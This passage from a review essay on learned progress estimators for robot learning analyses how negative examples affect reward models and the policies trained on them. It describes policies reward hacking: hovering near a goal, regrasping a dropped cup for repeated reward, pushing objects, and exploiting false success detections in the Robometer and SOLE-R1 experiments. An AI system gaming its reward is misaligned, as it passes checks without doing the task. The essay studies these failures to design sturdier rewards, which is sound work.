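The method for choosing progress scores is also weak. If each of ten independent scorings had only a 50% chance of ordering a pair correctly, at least one would do so 99.9% of the time. A set of scores can pass the check by luck and still drop at the wrong moment. Repeated scorings by one model aren't fully independent, but the check is clearly a poor test of timing. Somewhat surprisingly, these examples helped most on the tasks where timing and quality matter most.

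### The dispute over real failures

Tian and colleagues argue that although general-purpose models have already learned from plenty of accidents and failures on the web, such data rarely show robots and don't include human judgments of how bad the behaviour was. The other results support them so far. GPT-5 mini caught only 20% of failures in the alarm test. In another test in *Robometer*, it picked the better of two attempts only 55.5% of the time from their last frames, while Robometer did so 82.5% of the time from the full videos. But GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini date from August 2025, and newer models may do better.

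Limited sensing might explain some of these errors. A camera can't measure how firmly a gripper holds a cup, and Zhang and colleagues recommend in their survey that future estimators also use force and touch. Tian and colleagues respond that people judge these attempts accurately without such signals. Their argument is convincing for visible failures such as spilled nuts, which touch sensors wouldn't help to detect, but less so when the camera misses the decisive moment, because an evaluator next to the robot can look from another angle. Force sensors could also detect some failures earlier, such as a cup beginning to slip before it visibly moves.

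Another proposal is to make estimators report when they are uncertain, which would avoid the cost and danger of collecting failures. Tian and colleagues object that developers can't measure how often a model mistakes a failure for a success by using successes alone. If a developer chooses a threshold that 95% of successful attempts exceed, the false alarm rate is 5%, but anywhere from 0% to 100% of failures could also exceed the threshold.

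SAFE, which Liang and colleagues describe in their survey, sets its alarm threshold using successful attempts but learns its failure score from both successful and failed ones. The uncertainty method in the alarm test caught no failures. This is only weak evidence against using a progress estimator's uncertainty, because the method measured a policy's uncertainty. Even an imperfect uncertainty estimate could help a developer choose which attempts a person should review.

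The last alternative is to replace learned scores with rules that a program can check, such as "the lid must reach the table without touching the bowl". Rules are easier to inspect and correct, and they can include safety requirements that a demonstration never makes explicit. Tian and colleagues reply that such rules have proved hard to write for the full variety of real tasks, though they expect rules and learned rewards to complement each other. Outside a simulator, the program also needs a way to detect whether the lid touched the bowl. If it uses a learned model for this, that model too needs examples both with and without contact.

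Tian and colleagues propose a cycle in which real failures improve simulators, the simulators produce more varied synthetic failures for training, and robots using the improved estimators reveal new kinds of mistakes. They mainly ask laboratories and companies to stop discarding the failures that already occur in routine testing, especially those in which the robot seems to be making progress. They don't ask researchers to cause dangerous accidents on purpose.

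## Effects on policy learning

Training a policy tests an estimator more harshly than scoring a fixed set of recordings does, because the policy changes in response to the scores. Overrating an empty gripper next to the shelf counts as one error on a benchmark, but a policy trained on that estimator's scores may learn to produce the scene on every attempt. The damage depends on how the score is converted into a reward.

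### Rewarding changes in the score

One method pays the policy for each change in the score. Write $\Phi_t$ for the estimator's score at step $t$, so that the reward is $r_t = \Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t$. Suppose a robot that is holding a cup drops it and picks it up again:

| Estimator | Cup held | Cup dropped | Cup held again | Reward for the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers its score after a drop | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 + 0.2 = 0 |
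| Tracks elapsed time | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 |

The rewards over an attempt add up to the last score minus the first, so the total can't exceed 1, however often the robot repeats the loop. A pure clock would also give a reward of 0.2 for any other two steps, including useful ones, so it gives the policy no reason to prefer or avoid dropping the cup. If attempts end on success, however, a clock favours slow work, because longer attempts collect more reward.

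A policy can more easily exploit an estimator that responds to some events and not others. If the score rises whenever the gripper closes on the cup but doesn't fall when the cup drops, repeatedly dropping and regrasping the cup yields more reward than most other behaviour until the score reaches 1.

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed that a slightly different version of this reward is safe to add to another reward. Their version, called potential-based shaping, is $\gamma\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is usually just below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Over an attempt of $T$ steps, the intermediate scores cancel:

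$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left(\gamma\Phi_{t+1}-\Phi_t\right) = \gamma^T\Phi_T-\Phi_0 .$$

If the score counts as zero once the attempt is over, the sum is $-\Phi_0$, whatever the robot did in between. Adding the shaping reward therefore can't change which policy is best under the other reward, though a poor estimator can make that policy harder to find.

This protection requires another reward, such as a reliable success signal, because the shaping reward alone would give every policy the same total. Without a success signal, researchers must count the estimator's final score as reward, and an estimator that overrates a failed ending can then determine what the policy learns. Negatives should therefore matter most when the estimator is the only source of reward. With a success signal, they should mainly affect how fast the policy learns, although an hour of training on a real robot may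 be too short to overcome a misleading reward.

### Rewarding the score itself

ReWiND, Robometer and SOLE-R1 all use the progress score itself as the reward at each step, rather than the change in score. A robot that holds a cup just above the shelf, with a score of 0.9, therefore receives a reward of 0.9 for every step it waits. Because the score is correct, training the estimator on better negative examples would not remove this incentive to wait.

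In ReWiND, Zhang and colleagues add a bonus for success:

$$r_t = R(o_{1:t}, z) + r_{\text{success}}\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{success at } t].$$

In simulation, the bonus is 200, an attempt lasts at most 128 steps, and success ends it. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting one more step before finishing adds 0.9 in reward but reduces the discounted value of the bonus by 1%, or about 2, so finishing at once is better. This holds for any bonus above about 90, so the bonus of 125 used on the real robot would also be enough at the same discount. Without discounting, waiting until the last step to finish would always give a higher return.

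The choice between hovering and placing the cup is harder for a policy that often fails at the last step. Ignoring the time limit, hovering at 0.9 is worth 0.9/0.01 = 90. Suppose a failed placement leaves the cup on the table for good at a score of 0.3, which is worth 30. Trying to place the cup is then better than hovering only if it succeeds at least 35% of the time. If the estimator failed to detect the drop and kept the score at 0.9, a failed placement would be worth as much as hovering, and trying would always be the better choice. So when the score itself is the reward, scoring failures correctly can make a policy too cautious.

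In its robot experiments, *Robometer* instead subtracts 1 from the reward at every step until success, so hovering at 0.9 gives −0.1 per step and leaving the cup on the table gives −0.7. The policy therefore no longer gains by waiting. But the penalties stop when the attempt ends, so the policy also benefits from anything the success detector mistakes for success.

### ReWiND's policies

Zhang and colleagues first trained a policy on demonstrations of 20 Meta-World tasks, then trained it further on eight new tasks using ReWiND's rewards. They chose new tasks on which the initial policy already behaved reasonably. After 100,000 steps per task, with three runs each, the interquartile mean success rate (the average over the middle half of the runs) was 79%.

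The best alternative, Video-Language Critic, reached about 40%, judging by the relative improvement that Zhang and colleagues report. Policies that received only the success bonus ended near zero, below the initial policy. A dense reward clearly helped with so little training.

The comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of negative examples. Video-Language Critic's original training includes failed attempts, but Zhang and colleagues trained it on their own demonstrations, which contain no failures. Its network and training loss also differ from ReWiND's.

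The results also cast some doubt on whether rollout ranking predicts how well a reward trains policies. Video-Language Critic scored −0.18 on rollout ranking and fine-tuned LIV scored 0.47, yet Video-Language Critic produced the better policies. Its scores followed frame order slightly better on new successful videos, with a rank correlation of 0.62 compared with 0.55 for fine-tuned LIV. When a separate signal identifies success, a reward that points the policy in roughly the right direction may be enough, even if it ranks failures badly.

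On a real two-armed robot, an hour of training with ReWiND raised average success over five tasks from 12% to 68%. With Video-Language Critic, it rose from 8% to 10%. The tasks included folding a towel, opening a bin surrounded by clutter and putting a "fruit-colored object" in a box. A person signalled success and reset the scene, so the policy did not depend on the estimator to recognize a finished task. Zhang and colleagues considered a threshold on the score instead, but the range of scores varied too much between tasks.

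The researchers also penalized the policy for moving far from its initial behaviour. When this penalty was weaker, policies sometimes learned to move a cup with the arm instead of picking it up. The researchers describe this as a local optimum, which we would expect if the estimator gave partial credit for any movement of the cup towards its goal. However, ReWiND did not help policies that began by confidently doing the wrong task, partly because the penalty kept them close to that behaviour.

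Neither these experiments nor those in the appendices trained a policy with the version of ReWiND that lacks rewinding. The nearest substitute is the fine-tuned LIV, which ranked rollouts about as well as that version and led to worse policies than the full ReWiND did. But LIV scores single images, which could also explain its worse policies. The gains show that ReWiND as a whole is a useful reward, but not how much rewinding contributes.

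### Training policies with and without failure data

*Robometer* includes a more direct test. It used each of the three versions trained on simulated LIBERO tasks (progress only, with comparisons, and with comparisons and failures) to reward policies learning two new tasks from scratch: closing a drawer and closing a microwave. A fourth set of policies received a reward only for success. There were five runs per reward.

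Policies learned fastest with the version trained on failed attempts, needing a quarter to half as many steps as policies rewarded only for success. The paper shows the differences between the three trained versions as learning curves without numbers, so it is hard to say how much the failures added beyond the comparisons.

The two versions trained with comparisons share the same pretrained model and loss, so comparing them tests the effect of negatives much better than comparing ReWiND with Video-Language Critic does. The main remaining confound is the amount of data, which the failed attempts more than doubled. A control trained with the same number of additional successes instead of the failures would show whether the failures themselves mattered.

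The choice of tasks also limits the result. To compare learning speed, the researchers picked tasks that policies eventually learn from the success reward alone. Negatives could therefore speed up learning but could hardly determine whether a policy learned the task at all. Both tasks consist mainly of pushing something shut. A robot can miss the door or pull it open again, but it can't drop or spill anything, or lose its grasp halfway through. The benefit of negatives could be larger on tasks where such mistakes are common, or smaller if the estimator doesn't recognize them.

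In Nie and colleagues' controlled test of Event2Reward on four longer simulated tasks, by contrast, comparisons between successes and failures didn't help the policies, but labels relating moments within the same recording nearly doubled their success rate. One plausible explanation is that comparing whole attempts helps an estimator learn what a good ending looks like but not when the score should fall. On a short task such as closing a drawer, recognizing the ending may be most of what the policy needs.

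### False successes on a real robot

Robometer's real-robot experiments show how much depends on detecting success. In the first task, the robot had to move a bowl from a tall dish rack to the table. It used π0, a general-purpose policy that initially succeeded 20% of the time. The researchers left π0 unchanged and trained a small second policy to choose the random noise from which π0 generates its actions. This restricts the robot to behaviour that π0 can already produce, which probably limits how far it can exploit errors in the reward.

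The reward model's output also determined when an attempt counted as a success, and a person only reset the scene. Success required a value above 0.6 on Robometer's separate success output, or the top score of 5 from RoboReward.

| | Robometer | RoboReward |
|---|---|---|
| Success before training | 20% | 20% |
| Success after 10,000 steps, bowl | 85% | 55% |
| Success after 10,000 steps, two-stage task | 70% | 20% |
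| Correct detections of success, bowl | 18 | 6 |
| False detections of success, bowl | 0 | 45 |

Each success rate comes from 20 attempts, so the bowl results are 17 successes compared with 11. A difference of six could be partly luck, but the detection counts are much clearer. Of RoboReward's 51 success detections during training, 45 were wrong, often because the robot had moved some other object. Each false detection ended the attempt and rewarded the policy for the wrong behaviour, so it is somewhat surprising that the policy still improved.

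In the two-stage task, the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. At first it often dropped the corn near the pot. RoboReward frequently gave this a 5, which let the robot move on to the lid, and the trained policy dropped the corn in various parts of the dish rack. The reward design made this error more harmful. The reward for each step was 1 lower in the first stage than in the second, so the policy gained reward by reaching the second stage even when the corn was in the wrong place.

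RoboReward made these mistakes even though its training data included cut-off videos and instructions rewritten to name the wrong object, which are negatives meant to prevent them. What it learned from those negatives evidently didn't carry over well enough to this cluttered table.

It is also unclear how much of Robometer's advantage comes from its own negatives. Robometer also has a separate output for success, trained on more data, and its progress score is continuous, while RoboReward's has only five levels. An experiment in which a person signalled success for both models would separate the effect of the progress rewards from that of success detection. ReWiND's experiments used such a signal, so better success detection can't explain its gains.

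### Learning from existing recordings

A policy can also learn from a fixed set of recordings without acting during training, which is called offline reinforcement learning. It can't explore new situations that the estimator overrates, but it learns to copy recorded failures if the estimator gives them high scores.

*Robometer* tested this on a low-cost robot arm of a type that was not in its training data. The researchers recorded 30 successes and 45 failures for putting bread in an oven. For putting a bowl on a plate, they recorded 20 successes and 15 failures, and the same numbers for each of two related tasks in the same cluttered scene. Averaged over the bread and bowl tasks, the success rate with Robometer's rewards was 2.4 times that with the best alternative. RoboReward did about as well as a reward given only at the end of successful recordings.

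The researchers tried three discount factors for each reward and kept the best result. Robometer worked best with the lowest, 0.9. At that setting, a reward 30 steps away counts for only about 4% of its value, so a reward at the end has little influence on early actions. A dense reward doesn't have this problem. RoboReward often gave high scores to poor attempts, but it also had only five levels for rewarding intermediate steps, so Robometer's lead could come from its finer scale as well as from scoring the failures lower.

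Estimators can also select recordings for a policy to imitate. In another experiment, the researchers cut 50 long recordings of a robot doing several tasks into 615 segments. Each method picked 100 segments for a given instruction, and the researchers fine-tuned a general-purpose policy on each selection. Policies trained on Robometer's selections had success rates averaging 4.5 times those of the best alternative on two tasks, stirring a pot and opening a drawer. Some of the other methods also picked mostly relevant segments but included more failed and partial attempts. Policies trained on segments chosen by SigLIP, a model that matches images to text, often reached the right object but then failed to complete the task.

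In a smaller test, each method had to pick five recordings of a robot unzipping a pencil case from a set that included other tasks. Robometer, using its progress scores, picked three successes and two partial successes, while RoboReward picked two failures and three recordings of other tasks. This suggests that recognizing failures is useful even when the policy never explores, but the models differ in too many ways to attribute the result to failure data alone.

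### When the estimator is the only reward

In SOLE-R1, Schroeder and colleagues set a much harder test, in which robots begin with random actions and get no demonstrations or success signal. The reward at each step is the predicted progress, rescaled and limited to a fixed range. The researchers also tried potential-based shaping, but found using the progress score directly was sufficient.

Policies reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 of 40 tasks with SOLE-R1, compared with 7 tasks with GPT-5 and 5 with Gemini. With Robometer, RoboReward and ReWiND, success rates exceeded 40% on four Meta-World tasks, but policies had almost no success elsewhere. The simulated tasks had three runs each, while the real-robot tasks had only one.

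Robometer's poor result here is consistent with its 85% on the bowl task because the conditions were very different. In the bowl experiment, the robot started with a competent policy, could only choose among that policy's actions and received an extra reward based on detected success. A policy that starts with random actions spends much longer in situations unlike those in Robometer's training videos, and it has no other reward to correct errors in Robometer's score. So an estimator's success in one of these settings is little evidence that it will succeed in the other.

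Schroeder and colleagues compared perceived success with true success to find out why policies failed. Perceived success is the highest progress that the estimator predicted during an attempt, averaged over attempts. True success is calculated the same way from the simulator's own reward. High perceived success with low true success indicates reward hacking. If both are low, the estimator correctly scored the attempts as incomplete but gave the policy too little guidance. Because perceived success uses the highest score, a single overrated moment in each attempt can make a failure look like reward hacking.

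When GPT-5 and Gemini supplied the rewards, training failed mostly through reward hacking, while with SOLE-R1 it failed more often because the rewards were too flat or noisy. Removing the simulated deviations made reward hacking more common. Removing the written reasoning led to more failures in which the score stayed flat for long periods and hardly responded to small but important changes. The simulated deviations therefore seem to make the score harder to exploit, while the reasoning seems to make it more informative.

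The reversed video that remained in the training data was evidently not enough to prevent exploitation when the policy had no other reward. This is some of the strongest evidence that the source of the negatives affects policy learning, although the deviations also gave the model more varied data and exact labels from the simulator.

The form of the reward probably made the problem worse. When the reward equals the score, a policy is rewarded at every step it hovers near the target, which is one of the exploits that policies learned when the estimator was trained without the deviations. If the reward were instead the change in the score, the policy would be rewarded only for getting closer to the target, so the same estimator might have been harder to exploit.

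Schroeder and colleagues also used SOLE-R1 to steer a pretrained policy towards one goal in a cluttered scene with an ambiguous instruction. The success rate rose from 2% to a median of 12%, while a reward given only for success had no effect.

### Penalizing predicted failure

Failure data can also enter the reward through a separate prediction. *FIERCE* (Tan, Tu et al., 2026) trains a model to estimate progress from what has happened so far and, separately, the risk that the attempt will eventually fail if the robot carries out a proposed series of actions. For example, pushing a misaligned connector towards its socket increases both apparent progress and the risk of a jam, while pulling back to realign it lowers both.

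The reward combines four terms:

$$r_t = s_t + \alpha\left(\gamma^{\ell}\Phi_{t+\ell} - \Phi_t\right) - \beta f_t - c\,\ell .$$

The first term, $s_t$, is zero until the attempt ends, then adds a fixed amount for success or subtracts the same amount for failure, as judged by an independent check. The second term is potential-based shaping with the estimated progress $\Phi$, which is set to zero once the attempt ends. The third subtracts a penalty for the predicted risk $f_t$, and the last subtracts $c$ for each of the $\ell$ steps in the action series. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the progress and risk terms. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the time and risk penalties change which policy is best, so the guarantee for shaping doesn't cover the whole reward.

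Small policies were trained for two real tasks, inserting a peg into a hole and stacking cups. They first imitated demonstrations and then practised for 300 attempts per task.

| Version | Success, peg | Success, cups |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30% | 38% |
| Robometer as the progress estimator | 80% | 86% |
| FIERCE without the risk penalty | 82% | 88% |
| FIERCE with a risk estimate that ignores the proposed actions | 78% | 84% |
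| FIERCE without updates to the estimator during policy training | 83% | 89% |
| Full FIERCE | 91% | 93% |

With the risk penalty, the policies also reached 80% success sooner, after 180 attempts instead of 270 on the peg and after 150 instead of 210 on the cups. (A table in the paper gives slightly different numbers, but Tan and colleagues tested the policies only every 30 attempts, which fits the ones above.)

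Removing the risk penalty tests whether using predicted failure in the reward helps. It doesn't test the value of negatives in the estimator's training, because the estimator still learns from failed attempts when the penalty is removed. The penalty also creates time pressure because it applies at every decision, so a robot that makes more decisions accumulates a larger penalty even if the risk stays constant. Some of the improvement could come from this time pressure, and replacing the risk penalty with a larger time penalty would show how much.

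The results for the other versions suggest that a risk penalty helps only if the risk predictions are accurate. When the risk was estimated without the proposed actions, the policies did slightly worse than with no penalty. Tan and colleagues point out that retraining the estimator without the actions may also have changed it in other ways.

Updating the estimator during training also helped, which makes sense because the risk of failure depends on the policy, as it does for value functions that learn from outcomes alone. However, the updates add new successes as well as new failures, so the gain can't be attributed to the failures alone.

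All of these results come from one training run per version, and Tan and colleagues say that the number of test attempts is not fully documented. With only one run each, the full system's lead of four to nine percentage points over the version without the risk penalty or updates could easily be due to chance.

### The missing experiment

To measure how negatives affect policies, one would train several versions of an estimator that differ only in their negatives, then use each version to train the same policy. Robometer's LIBERO experiment does this for failed attempts and SOLE-R1's does it for simulated deviations, but neither controls for the amount of data. Nie and colleagues' experiment keeps the recordings the same and changes only the labels, but it uses only one reward model per version and doesn't compare different sources of negatives.

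A fuller experiment could compare six versions of one estimator, all starting from the same pretrained model. One would train only on successful demonstrations. Four would each add one other kind of data, in equal numbers, chosen from rewound clips, perturbed rollouts, recorded mistakes and failed attempts by a policy. The sixth would add the same number of extra successful demonstrations, to measure the effect of more data. Each version would need several training runs because a policy can find different errors in two estimators trained on identical data.

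The policy's starting point, training method and number of steps should also stay the same. Half of the runs could use the simulator's success signal and the other half only the estimator. If negatives mainly speed up learning, the versions should differ little by the end of the runs that use the success signal. If negatives keep the policy from exploiting the estimator, the versions should differ much more in the runs without that signal. Repeating some runs with a reward for changes in the score would test whether negatives still help when the policy gets no reward for hovering.

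The tasks should include both mistakes that the robot can recover from, such as drops, and mistakes that it can't undo, such as spills. Estimators trained on rewound clips will probably handle drops relatively well but spills poorly. The researchers should also save each policy's attempts from late in training and compare the estimator's scores with true progress, since by then the policy may have found errors in the estimator that don't appear in any fixed test set.

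With three training runs per estimator and five policy runs per training run on each of four tasks, this comes to 360 policy runs with the success signal and 360 without it. That is a lot, but probably fewer than Schroeder and colleagues needed to compare SOLE-R1 with ten other reward models on 40 tasks.
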